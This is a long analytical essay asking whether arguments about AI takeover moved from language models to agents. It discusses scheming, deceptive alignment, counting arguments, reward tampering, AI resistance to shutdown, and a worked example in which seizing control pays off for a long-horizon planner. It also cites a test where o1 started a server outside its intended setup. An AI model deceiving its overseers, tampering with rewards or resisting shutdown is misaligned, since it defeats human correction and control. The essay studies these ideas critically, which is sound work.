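Cotra concluded that takeover would be more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this training method works well enough to automate science, and companies take only basic precautions against takeover. She didn't defend these three assumptions in the essay, and she didn't think two of them were necessarily true.

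Cotra said that Magma goes beyond training a model to imitate what people would do, and designs tasks to encourage long-range planning. In the accompanying *Appendices*, she described the approach that worried her as training "more and more powerful RL agents on diverse tasks". A pure text predictor corresponds only to the first stage of Alex's training, and the danger in her story comes after that.

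Cotra was warning about what would happen if companies applied their existing training methods to much harder tasks. A reader could easily take her scenario to be about chatbots, because she stressed that companies already used all the ingredients of its training method, which she called "human feedback on diverse tasks". One of those ingredients was RLHF, which produced ChatGPT four months later. But RLHF usually scores a single reply, while Alex gets rewards for the results of a long series of actions.

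### Could text prediction be enough?

In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a list of reasons to expect disaster. In one item, he wrote that it is hard, and probably impossible, to make a powerful system entirely by training it to imitate human words, because words record so little of the thinking behind them. He made an exception for a system powerful enough to contain inner intelligences that work out what the humans are thinking, but he thought such a system would no longer really be imitating human thought.

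Yudkowsky returned to the subject in April 2023 in *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators*. He disputed the common view that a model trained on human text could become at most as intelligent as the people who wrote it, arguing that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone listing products of two prime numbers can pick 53 and 61, multiply them, and write "3,233, 53, 61". A model reading from left to right sees 3,233 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Likewise, a scientist can report the result of an experiment just by observing it, but a model has to predict the result before reading it.

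If Yudkowsky was right, a text predictor's ability isn't capped at that of the best human writers. This doesn't show that training would get a model past that level, and he didn't expect language models to factor large numbers. He thought such models would probably not think as people do, but the essay doesn't claim that they would have goals or try to harm anyone. Together, the essay and the item from 2022 put his view close to Carlsmith's. He thought training on text could produce a dangerous planner if it went far enough, but he didn't claim that GPT-4 was one.

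Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, said in a 2022 talk that most of the existential risk from AI comes from scheming. He gave the talk at Anthropic and elsewhere, and it was published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?* In it, he set out to argue that scheming is "the default outcome of machine learning", without making an exception for language models.

Hubinger's argument applies only if the training tasks are so hard and varied that a model must fully understand what its trainers want to do well. He illustrated this with a video game agent that was supposed to collect a gold coin. The coin was always at the right edge of the screen, so the agent learned to go right. Trainers can correct this by moving the coin around. He thought enough such corrections would leave only models that understand the aim.

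But a model can understand the aim without sharing it. Hubinger compared the possible kinds of model to three people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he already wants what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he cares about the Bible and studies it to learn what it tells him to do. Blaise Pascal, who argued that believing in God is a good bet, follows it to get something else. All three kinds of model behave perfectly during training, so nobody can tell them apart by their behaviour.

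Which one training produces depends on its "inductive biases", its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. In Hubinger's example, a network trained on blue things of one shape and red things of another could learn to sort them by colour or by shape, but it always learns colour. He said that researchers don't understand these biases very well, so he considered two accounts of how they might work. His confidence about the default outcome is hard to reconcile with that limited understanding.

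I think the condition also fits a plain text predictor badly. Its trainers want it to predict the next word, and a deceptively aligned model would have to predict well in order to serve some later goal. Hubinger's critics did not take such a goal for granted either. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton listed goal-directed behaviour as one of four things a model must have before it can scheme. He expected companies to keep training powerful models roughly as they had trained GPT-4, and thought scheming very unlikely to result.

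Hubinger considered text predictors directly in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, written with Adam Jermyn and three others in February 2023. The paper treats a language model as a predictor of the world that people steer with prompts. For example, a user might ask the model to continue a web page dated 2040 that begins with the title of a brilliant paper on AI safety. The model must predict who would have written such a page. If it predicts that powerful AI systems will be writing most papers by 2040, and that some of these systems will be hostile, it may produce what a hostile AI would write. Following the generated paper's advice could do great damage.

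They called problems like this potentially fatal. But they also wrote that predictive models present "the easiest inner alignment problem that we are aware of", because training for prediction seemed less likely than the alternatives to produce a model with the wrong goal. So within a year, the proponent who had made the broadest claim about scheming saw plain prediction as the most promising case. He still considered it dangerous, mainly because the model might imitate a hostile agent without being one.

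### The warnings of spring 2023

Far more people heard about an open letter than read those essays. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on laboratories to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They asked about harms that existing systems might already cause, such as widespread propaganda and job losses. They also asked whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace us. The word "eventually" and the limit at GPT-4 both imply that the greatest danger would come from later systems.

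A week later Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that a six-month pause was not enough. He expected that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions would kill everyone on Earth. He did not claim that GPT-4 would do this; his concern was what happens after AI becomes smarter than people. He wanted governments to limit the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI. He would consider an exception for systems trained only on biology, as long as they never saw text from the internet and didn't start talking or planning.

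That exception suggests he regarded large models trained on internet text as one route to the danger. His *Time* article did not explain how a successor to GPT-4 would come to pursue anything. The open letter also warned about ever larger models without limiting its warning to agents. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of several leading AI companies, that mentioned a risk of extinction from AI without specifying what kind of AI.

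All of these warnings were about successors to the chatbots of the time, so it is wrong to say that they called ChatGPT an extinction threat. But they left out the condition that Ngo, Carlsmith and Cotra had spelled out for specialists. Someone who followed the subject only through the news had good reason to think that the danger came from making language models bigger, and would naturally see the later emphasis on agents as a change. I think this best explains why so many people find the charge plausible. It is fair to complain that the public case was incomplete, but the missing premise does not show that proponents replaced one claim with another.

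### Counting the schemers

One argument, now called the counting argument, did seem to apply to ordinary trained models, because it was based on the number of possible goals and relied little on how the models were trained. *Scheming AIs*, a report Carlsmith published in November 2023, examines this argument.

Suppose a model could have any of 100 goals and still get a perfect score in training. Two are the kind its trainers intended, such as giving a correct answer in the present conversation. The other 98 are ambitions that reach beyond training, such as filling the world with paperclips or calculating the digits of pi. A model with one of those 98 goals has a reason to behave well for now, because its trainers would otherwise change it. If training picked one of the 100 goals at random, the chance of getting such a model, called a schemer, would be 98%.

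Training doesn't pick at random, and Carlsmith included the phrase "other things equal". He also restricted the conclusion to goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme, and put the probability that such an AI would scheme, if trained by ordinary methods, at about 25%. He was not estimating how likely a text predictor is to have goals.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They showed that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion, that neural networks can't generalise from their training data. Alex Turner quoted a draft at length, with light edits, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*.

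In a small version of their example, a network has to learn which numbers from 1 to 10 are greater than 5. Its training data gives the right answers only for 1, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 10. Each of the other four numbers could get a yes or a no, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit the data, and only one of them is correct. If each rule were equally likely, the network would have a 1 in 16 chance of learning the correct one. In practice it would usually do much better, because training favours smooth and simple rules.

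Belrose and Pope's own example was a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are about 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the rules that fit the training examples but fail elsewhere vastly outnumber the rules that work on every problem. The network still generalised to problems it hadn't been trained on. They concluded that we can't predict what training will produce by counting the possibilities.

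In March 2024, Turner added an update to his essay describing Evan Hubinger's reply. Hubinger agreed that nobody should count rules, but said he had always counted settings of a network's weights, or used a weighting that favours shorter programs, much as AIXI does.

Suppose that 1,000 settings of the weights fit the six answers above. If 900 of them implement "greater than 5" and the other 100 are spread over the 15 wrong rules, a setting chosen at random has a 90% chance of implementing the correct rule. Counting settings is therefore compatible with generalisation, and it can still support a prediction of scheming if most of the settings that fit produce schemers.

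Turner answered that he didn't see how Hubinger's arguments could have been about settings of the weights, since Hubinger agreed that people don't understand those settings well enough to make such an argument work. I think Hubinger has a reasonable case that his arguments were about weights. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* he discussed research that compared how often training finds a particular solution with how often random weights that perform well produce it. But Turner is right that people don't know enough to make the argument work, because nobody has estimated what share of the settings that perform well would scheme.

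Refuting one argument for scheming doesn't make scheming unlikely, though, and Turner accepted that it doesn't prove scheming impossible. One commenter asked why Turner considered scheming so implausible to begin with. Another said that his concern came mostly from a vague intuition that scheming would help with a large class of goals, and that losing this version of the counting argument barely changed his view.

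### Turner on Bostrom and reinforcement learning

Turner traced part of the trouble to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had written that reinforcement-learning methods typically create a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal. He expected an intelligent system of that kind to take over the signal, and concluded that reinforcement learning "looks unpromising" as a way of giving an AI good values. Turner called this nonsense, noting that RLHF has since become one of the best tools for getting models to behave well.

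His objection concerns what a reward does. In a simple method called REINFORCE, which dates from 1992 or earlier, the change to the weights after an action is

*α* × *r* × ∇ log *p*

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the action, ∇ log *p* is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely, *r* is the reward, and *α* is a small constant. A reward of 2 moves the weights twice as far as a reward of 1, and a negative reward moves them the other way. The reward controls the size of the update and nothing else. A network that has learned to give polite answers this way need not know that rewards exist, let alone want them.

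Several commenters defended Bostrom. One argued that he was writing about reinforcement learning in which a system acts in the world and receives a reward that depends on the results, which is very different from having people rate a chatbot's answers. The commenter added that Bostrom had named the algorithms he had in mind and that REINFORCE was not among them. Others pointed to systems like AlphaGo, which look ahead through possible moves and choose the one with the best expected result. Such a program may give up pieces or territory when it is ahead, because only winning counts, not the margin.

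Turner replied that even AlphaZero guides its search with a learned estimate of who is winning, which is not the same as the reward. A commenter answered that with enough search the program reaches the ends of games, where the real results correct any errors in the estimate. They didn't agree in the end.

One commenter had known Turner's reading of REINFORCE since 2016 and had taught it to others, so he denied that the field had simply overlooked it. He recalled that in the mid-2010s the most impressive systems played games by searching for high-scoring moves, and many people expected advanced AI to work the same way. He conceded that this expectation looked mistaken in hindsight, given how companies train language models.

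Bostrom's passage therefore isn't a prediction about RLHF, and the good behaviour of chatbots trained with RLHF doesn't refute what he expected of a machine that plans to maximise its reward. But he and others misjudged which kind of reinforcement learning would matter first.

### "To stave off revisionism"

Turner found it implausible that companies would end up with a schemer by continuing to enlarge networks and applying pretraining and light RLHF. He wrote that he was not covering training "where we purposefully train an AI to be agentic and autonomous". He was worried about people building agents out of language models and giving them large projects, and about governments misusing AI.

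Turner then added a footnote "to stave off revisionism", insisting that people really had worried that making models bigger could lead to disaster, and that they had not always known the real danger lay in certain ways of training agents. No one else with a background in the field comes closer to accusing proponents of moving the goalposts. Turner had worked on related arguments and said he had misdirected thousands of hours into theorems about power-seeking, so his recollection deserves some weight. But he doesn't name anyone in the footnote who held the view and later denied it.

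One commenter still held a weak form of this view. This commenter agreed that pretraining and light RLHF probably wouldn't produce a schemer, but put the chance at about 5% rather than 0.1%, and did not find that reassuring. The estimate was for models powerful enough to make humanity obsolete, and the commenter wasn't sure light training could ever produce those. Another commenter said most of his expectation of doom came from things that don't look like language models scheming.

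They also had trouble saying what "light" meant. The commenter who gave the 5% estimate used the word for training that steers a model without teaching it anything really new, and thought that a single round on fewer than 100,000 rated examples would surely count. He suspected that GPT-4 and Claude 3 had already received more than light training, because their makers probably rewarded them for writing code that worked. If so, Turner's reassurance applied to a kind of model that the leading companies were already moving away from.

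One commenter asked about a different plan, in which a company would train a model for an extremely long time on tasks where only the outcome counts, until it learned to pursue outcomes in general. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, although he didn't think doom would follow by default. "You train for agency, you might well get agency," he wrote. The commenter thought that many people who worried about scheming also thought this kind of training was probably the best way to make powerful, general AI.

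Nobody named here took back a claim about plain language models during these exchanges. Ngo had said such models might never become agents, and Carlsmith and Cotra had said the main danger lay elsewhere. Hubinger gave up counting rules but said he had never meant to count them, and he did not withdraw his broader claim about machine learning. Turner did change his mind, and he told his readers so.

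## How was the argument restated around agents after 2023, and what is new in it?

By late 2023, critics were asking the people who had expected agents when they would change their minds, since language models had turned out to be "not very want-y". Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, put the objection in those words and answered it in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posted on 24 November. Four more restatements followed over the next two years. All five place the danger in systems that plan or pursue something, but they differ on which training produces such systems and how safe other systems are.

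### Long tasks and wanting

Soares started from two weaknesses of the AI of 2023. It was bad at long tasks, such as a large and novel engineering project or a series of books with lots of foreshadowing, and it rarely behaved as though it wanted anything. He claimed that these were more or less the same fact. His argument runs like this:

1. A long task in the real world keeps running into surprises.
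2. A system that wanders off towards something else after each surprise won't finish. To succeed reliably, it has to keep returning to its target.
3. Returning to a target despite obstacles is what he calls wanting "in the behaviorist sense". It implies nothing about feelings.
4. The target need not be the one that training rewarded or that a user asked for.
5. A person who tries to shut the system down is one more obstacle, and the system is very good at getting past obstacles.

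Nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, he wrote, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start talking about its goals. A chess program already wants to win in this limited sense, because it steers the board towards checkmate however its opponent plays.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, partly because the third is a definition. Soares called the connection "almost tautological". The danger comes from the last two, and he admitted offering even less argument for step 4. Step 5 requires more than persistence, because the system must also treat interference from its owners like any other obstacle. Steps 1 to 3 don't imply that it would. A self-driving car could find another road when one is closed and still stop when a passenger tells it to.

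Some readers also objected that people could finish long tasks using a language model that wants nothing, because the loop that keeps calling the model supplies the persistence and the prompt supplies the target. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader defended Soares by arguing that language models already want things, to some degree, once they have been trained with RLHF, prompted and put in such a loop. That reply preserves the claim that ability and wanting go together. But it also means that owners can redirect many systems that "want" things by editing a sentence in the prompt, so the worrying cases are those in which the target is in the weights.

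Yudkowsky claimed in 2008 that an AI needs goals in order to decide how to think. Soares's claim is narrower, because he expected goals to appear only as systems got better at long tasks full of obstacles. Chatbots are therefore evidence against Yudkowsky's claim but not against Soares's. Soares presented his claim as close to obvious and did not mention that anyone had made a stronger one.

A later reviewer on LessWrong agreed that the point was "not remotely novel" but added that it doesn't show we are doomed, and listed three ways to avoid disaster. An AI might want to finish its task but want even more to act with integrity. Its builders might shape what it wants so that turning on people never appeals to it. Or people might choose not to build such systems and keep humans in the loop, for instance by using oracles.

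### Where the wants come from

Yudkowsky and Soares discussed step 4 at much greater length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's online *Resources for Chapter 3* repeats the behavioural definition of wanting and states that building AIs that can do "sufficiently impressive things" will tend to make them want things. Chapter 4 is called "You Don't Get What You Train For".

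According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's argument begins with how companies make AI systems. Engineers run a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right. They don't write the AI's drives, and nobody can read the drives from the numbers afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Our ancestors did better if they found energy-rich food, but evolution gave them a taste for sugar rather than a desire for calories. Once people had the technology, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used Oreos and Doritos to make the same point, that a taste which led people to eat healthily in one environment stopped doing so after technology advanced.

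An AI trained to win people's approval could go wrong in a similar way. While it is weak, being helpful is the best way to get approval. If it became powerful, it might find that drugging people makes them express more happiness, or it might turn out to have a preference as unrelated to human welfare as sucralose is to energy. Yudkowsky and Soares think very few of the drives training could produce would keep people flourishing in all circumstances. They conclude that a superhuman AI would persistently pursue something else and take the resources it needed, much as people destroy orangutans' forests without having anything against orangutans.

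To show that persistence has already begun to appear, they describe a test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems, but the programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers. The model found an open port, started the server itself and completed the challenge. The test illustrates steps 1 to 3 of Soares's earlier argument well, but it's weaker evidence for step 4 because the model was pursuing the goal it had been given.

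The claim that very few drives would be good for people has the same weakness as the counting argument for scheming, because the number of possible drives is weak evidence of which ones training finds. The comparison with evolution is also imperfect. Nobody checked the results of natural selection, whereas a company can notice bad behaviour and train the model again, as a dog breeder would select against biting. But a breeder can select only on what the dogs do, and the argument is about what an AI would do with options it won't have until it is powerful.

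Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, described a second way training could supply goals, which depends on language models. The people who wrote the training text were agents with goals, including staying alive, and some of them lied to achieve those goals. A model that learns to continue their writing learns to imitate many kinds of people, and the wording of a prompt can lead it to imitate someone who would deceive a user to protect himself. Imitation would not keep the model at a human level, because it has read far more than any one person and many fast copies of it can run at once and communicate easily.

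In none of the classic accounts of drives, such as Omohundro's or Bostrom's, do systems acquire goals by reading. The mechanism is also hard to reconcile with the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They expect drives that people would find bizarre, while Bengio and colleagues think that ordinary human self-preservation could be enough for disaster in a system with superhuman abilities. Evidence that models closely resemble the people they imitate would strengthen Bengio and colleagues' account and weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's.

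### Planning for reward

The most formal restatement was a proposal for regulation, *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), including Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper is about "long-term planning agents", especially RL agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people can.

Cohen and colleagues supposed that developers give such a system the goal of maximising its reward and that people at some point withhold the reward. The system would then have a strong incentive to stop people from intervening if it got the chance. It would also have an incentive to deceive them, which can arise in systems not trained by RL too. Tests are therefore unlikely to uncover the danger in a capable enough planner, so Cohen and colleagues concluded that governments should forbid developers to build one and strictly control the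 resources needed for it.

An example with invented numbers shows why they stressed long-term planning. An agent gets one unit of reward a day, and people intend to switch it off after 100 days. If it tries to seize control, it has a one in ten chance of securing the reward permanently, and failure ends the reward at once. If the agent counts only the next 10 days, behaving well yields 10 units and the attempt yields 1 on average. If it counts the next 10,000 days, behaving well yields 100 and the attempt yields 1,000 on average. The agent's abilities and reward are the same in both cases, so the longer planning horizon alone makes the attempt the better option.

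Bengio and colleagues described what taking control might mean for a system trained by rewards. A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by handing it fish, but a grown bear can take the fish. An AI that understands how its computer works might likewise realise that its rewards were numbers stored in the computer's memory, and that it could write those numbers itself. It would then want to make sure that nobody could switch it off. They cite a 2022 paper in which Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne found that, under mild assumptions, the policy that earns the most reward includes this kind of tampering. Hutter invented AIXI, so this is recognisably the argument from 2011 about reward-maximisers tampering with their inputs.

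Bengio and colleagues write that after training ends, an RL agent goes on trying to maximise the rewards it anticipates. Turner's objection to Bostrom, that rewards only adjust a network's weights, applies here too. The bear wanted fish before anyone trained it, but a network need not want rewards at all. A theorem about the best possible policy doesn't establish which policy training will find. Cohen and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by assuming the objective, but someone still has to show that real training produces systems that satisfy that assumption.

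### Which training crosses the line?

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, posted on LessWrong around the end of 2024, argues that language models are relatively safe but that reinforcement learning (RL) changes that. This comes closest to the position that critics find suspicious. OpenAI had introduced o1 three months earlier and reported that RL was a key part of the model's training.

The post's author reasoned that a pure language model learns to imitate human text, so little in its training pushes it beyond human ability. It picks one token at a time and has no reason to plan a strategic lie. If a program chains many of its answers together, people can read the intermediate steps. RL that rewards correct solutions to hard problems removes each of these protections. It rewards an early token for what the whole sequence achieves, just as the first line of a proof is useful only for what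 it makes possible later. The model is therefore rewarded for planning ahead, human ability is no longer the standard, and the model may write reasoning that looks sensible while concealing what it is really doing.

The author clearly did not change positions. The post links to an earlier one from April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, in which the author had already argued that pure language models were relatively safe. The author still thought so, but admitted having been too optimistic about how much effort companies would put into products that didn't need a more capable model underneath.

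The post exempts RLHF, and one commenter asked why, since RLHF also scores a whole reply and so rewards early tokens for what comes later. The author replied that planning helps a model solve complex problems much more than it helps it produce a passage somebody likes, and that RLHF adds little to a model's abilities. This reply describes a difference of degree and doesn't specify a task length or amount of training at which a language model stops being safe.

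Bengio and colleagues drew the line at less agentic systems. They agreed that a network trained only to model human text is not goal-directed, but wrote that instruction tuning and RLHF typically make it goal-directed, and that even an untuned model can be used in a goal-directed way inside a suitable loop. ChatGPT would therefore be on the safe side of the LessWrong post's line but already some way across theirs. A critic who hears "we only meant agents" can reasonably ask which line the speaker means.

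Another commenter under the LessWrong post thought that RL might even make AI easier to control. He imagined a small model and a large one learning sums such as 6 + 2 modulo 5, which is 3. The large model learns to give the answer directly, and nobody can tell how it got there. The small model can't do that, so RL rewards it for writing out steps that lead to the right answer. Since it failed without the steps, it probably relies on them to reach the answer, and people can read them. A third participant warned that written reasoning shows only part of what happens inside the network. The post's author preferred not to have the stronger abilities at all, and saw it as an advantage that AI without RL would be weaker.

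One commenter pointed out that o1's training rewarded correct answers to questions, not results in the world, so the usual worries were "not fully in play". The author agreed that RL on real-world tasks would be far more dangerous than RL on mathematics, and expected training on such tasks to become common. That expectation was right, since companies now train models this way in practice environments.

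### What stayed and what changed

The table compares these restatements with the main texts written before 2020.

| Work | Which systems are dangerous? | Where do their goals come from? | Are non-agents safe? | Will non-agents remain in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro, 2008 | Goal-seeking systems of any design | Designers | Not considered | Not considered, because he defined AI as goal-seeking |
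| Bostrom, 2012 and 2014 | Superintelligent agents with lasting goals | Mostly assumed, for instance from programmers | Oracles perhaps safer, but still dangerous | Powerful tools might come to contain agents |
| Yudkowsky, 2012 | Superhuman planners, including those that only answer | The standard by which they search for plans | Not if they are superintelligent | No clear forecast |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Mainly systems that act directly on the world | Badly specified rewards | Usually less harmful, with exceptions | Expected more autonomy |
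| Gwern, 2016 | Agents | People add agency because it pays | Thought the danger from tools mostly theoretical | Agents will tend to replace them |
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | Networks that search by a standard of their own | By-products of training | Often, though a planner might arise in any capable network | No clear forecast |
| Soares, 2023 | Systems that succeed at hard, long tasks | Things that went along with success in training | Lacking wants goes with lacking ability | Expected the gap to close |
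| Cohen and colleagues, 2024 | Superhuman long-term planners | The reward they have to maximise | Outside the proposed ban | Depends on regulation |
| *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, 2024 | Models that open-ended RL makes more capable | Training that rewards planning | Relatively safe | Expected companies to choose RL |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | Capable agents that have goals and can act | Rewards and the imitation of people | Yes, with precautions | Companies are turning to agents, but could choose otherwise |
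| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things | Unpredictable by-products of training | Great ability tends to bring wants | Ability will tend to turn them into agents |

Instrumental convergence is as important in most of the new versions as it was in the old ones. The system Soares describes removes whatever is in its way, Cohen and colleagues expect a planner to protect its reward, and Bengio and colleagues cite Omohundro to explain why an AI with some other goal would try to preserve itself. The arguments alone give a reader who rejected instrumental convergence in 2012 no new reason to accept it.

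The goals now come from training, and the training starts with a language model. Hubinger and colleagues had already attributed the goals to training in 2019. Starting with a language model reflects what companies were doing. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, in another *Science* paper from 2024, observed that companies were shifting their focus to general systems that can act and pursue goals. *Position* (2025), a paper about regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they take on their own, treated language models and similar systems as the driver of agent development. None of the older works in the table starts with a system that has been trained on most of the internet but has no goals yet.

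Opinion about non-agents also looks different, mainly because different people were writing. The LessWrong post and Bengio and colleagues treat AI that doesn't pursue goals as much less dangerous than Yudkowsky did in 2012, which is closer to what Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016. Yudkowsky has moved less. In 2012 he thought a superintelligent oracle would be dangerous, and in 2025 he and Soares expected an AI with impressive enough abilities to have wants. They don't say how impressive those abilities must be, which makes it easy to explain why any particular chatbot falls short.

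### A remedy that resembles an oracle

Bengio and colleagues exempted non-agents from their warning and proposed building one, which they called "Scientist AI". It would do research, check the actions that agents propose, and eventually help people develop superintelligence safely. They compared the design to earlier proposals for oracles, including the one that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied in 2012.

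The proposal divides agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Affordances are what a system is able to do in the world, and a completely paralysed person has almost none. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most such disasters. Scientist AI would keep its intelligence but have no goals, and it could only report probabilities.

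One component of the system, the world model, would propose theories that explain the available data. It would weigh each theory *T* by Bayes' rule, in which *D* is the data:

P(*T* | *D*) ∝ P(*T*) × P(*D* | *T*)

The other component, the inference machine, would use those weights to estimate how likely a proposed answer is. Suppose that eight out of ten patients who take a new drug recover. On one theory the drug works and 80% of patients recover, and on the other it does nothing and 50% would recover anyway. If we start by giving the first theory a 20% chance, the trial raises that to about 63%, because eight recoveries in ten are roughly seven times as likely if the drug works. The chance that the next patient who takes it recovers is then 0.63 × 0.8 + 0.37 × 0.5, or about 69%.

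A language model learns what people would write about the drug, and what they write might be an advertisement. Scientist AI would treat the advertisement as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would separately estimate whether its claims are true.

In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky doubted that a superintelligent system would become safe by only giving answers. Bengio and colleagues have a better response to part of that doubt than Karnofsky did. Karnofsky's tool searched for the plan with the highest score and then had to describe it. Scientist AI gives probabilities and doesn't choose them for their effects. Each question has one correct probability given the theories and data, so in the ideal case the system has no freedom to pick a number that would influence anyone. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, it could predict what would happen if it didn't exist or if its answer affected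 nobody, much like the counterfactual oracle.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real network could only approximate the correct probabilities and might miss good theories. They argue that more computing power would bring it closer to the right answer, whereas it seems to make present-day systems more deceptive. But their guarantee applies only as computing power grows without limit, and Bostrom's warning was about what a powerful search might contain before that point. Bengio and colleagues propose several defences, such as keeping the training objective independent of events in the real world and giving the system no lasting memory.

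Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent by running it in a loop, much like Tallinn's master program from 2011. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to estimate the probability that a question or answer will lead to harm, and blocking it if that probability exceeds a threshold. They add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

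The 2025 proposal was a research plan whose first stage was to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail for agents, so it does not show that Yudkowsky was wrong in 2012. But it gives the distinction between agents and non-agents a practical use. If Bengio and colleagues are right, developers could get many of the benefits of very capable AI without the agency that makes it dangerous. Yudkowsky's 2012 reply suggests that this would be much harder than it sounds.

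### Did proponents stop predicting malice?

An essay published in The Hinternet in November 2025 makes a version of the charge that concerns AI's intentions, not language models. It describes "something at least close to a motte-and-bailey retreat" over the previous two years or so, from predicting that AI would develop malign intentions towards people to insisting that it doesn't matter whether AI has intentions. Its main example is a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether Stockfish, a chess program, wants to win, and answer, "That's between you and your dictionary." The essay grants that Yudkowsky never promoted the idea that machines were about to become conscious. But it holds that much of his and Soares's argument makes sense only if they do, because whether an AI is conscious and really wants things affects what it will do.

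Earlier texts count against the first half of this accusation. In 2008, Omohundro described a chess robot that would resist being unplugged because it could then win no more games. In 2012, Bostrom described a superintelligence that would threaten people while caring only about the digits of pi. Neither machine was malicious. Bengio and colleagues likewise write that their scenarios don't involve a fictional villain's hatred of humanity. The Hinternet essay cites no earlier text in which Yudkowsky or Soares predicted malign intentions, at least where it introduces the accusation.

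Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that we can predict Stockfish will beat us without deciding whether it wants to. But that prediction covers only what happens on the chessboard. Stockfish has never tried to stop an opponent from closing the laptop, although losing power would prevent it from winning. Someone who said that Stockfish wants to win, and then expected it to defend itself as Omohundro's robot did, would be wrong. Saying that a system wants something is therefore not enough to predict what it will do. We also need to know how widely it pursues its target and which obstacles it will try to overcome.

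Knowing whether an AI is conscious wouldn't tell us that either, since a system with no experiences could treat its off switch as an obstacle and a conscious one could be content to stop. The Hinternet essay is right that the definition matters to the prediction, but the definition has to include the range of situations in which the AI keeps steering towards its goal.

### Do the classical arguments need an open revision?

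AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) is a friendlier criticism. It says that important details of the arguments by Bostrom, Omohundro, Russell and Yudkowsky are out of date, and that people should admit this but keep worrying.

The article divides the classical case into orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only that great intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. According to the article, the usual arguments use a stronger version, in which an AI's goal is like a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. That describes language models poorly, because they learn by imitating people and mostly seem to have vaguely human goals in conversation. They have also become excellent at reasoning without becoming maximisers. It is hard to imagine,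 according to the article, Claude 4 or GPT-5 fetching some paperclips and then consuming the world to recount them.

Other writers had reached similar conclusions. *Role Architectures*, a post about using language models for important tasks, says that high-level intelligence has appeared "in systems that have no inherent goals". *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* applies the point to agents. It starts from a probability of about 10% that general AI would lead to a catastrophe through misaligned goals, and argues that the rise of agents built from language models should lower such estimates roughly tenfold. On that view, shifting the discussion from chatbots to agents doesn't justify the old level of alarm, because the agents people are actually building inherit their model's familiarity with human wishes.

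AI Frontiers also questions instrumental convergence itself. It cites J. Dmitri Gallow, who in 2024 found "grains of truth" in the thesis but thought it fell far short of making catastrophe the default outcome. Peter Salib, who co-wrote the article, had argued that a rational AI might decline to build a more powerful successor because it couldn't be sure the successor would share its goals, which is also why people should hesitate to build one.

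The best reply starts from the article's own observation that reasoning models begin as imitators, but that their RL with verifiable rewards resembles how AlphaZero learned to play in ways that people find alien. If language models have human-like goals because they imitate people, there is less reason to expect such goals from training that relies less on imitation. Soares could add that it is unsurprising that there were no maximisers in early 2025, since the models were still weak at long tasks. Even perfect imitation would not remove the danger that Bengio and colleagues describe, because the people being imitated don't want to die.

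That reply leaves the risk in place, but it doesn't justify treating an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals. Anyone who still argues that nearly all possible goals are bad for people has to explain why a system that began by learning from human writing would end up with one of them. AI Frontiers puts more weight on a danger that can arise without strange goals. People and capable AIs may compete for scarce resources, as people do with one another, and each side's behaviour will depend on what it expects from the other. It proposes letting sufficiently capable AIs own property, make contracts and bring certain lawsuits, so that they have something to gain from peace.

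## Have language models trained by reinforcement behaved as the argument predicts?

If the restated argument is right, the more developers train a model to achieve outcomes, the more it should use means that nobody asked for. Some of these means, such as cheating on a test, help only with the current task. Others, such as staying switched on, would help with almost any goal, and instrumental convergence is a claim about these. A model might learn to cheat without developing a general tendency to keep itself running, so evidence of cheating supports only part of the argument.

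The prediction is about how training changes a model, so comparing models that have had more and less of it gives more direct evidence than a striking incident, which involves whatever models someone happened to be running.

### One model at sixteen stages

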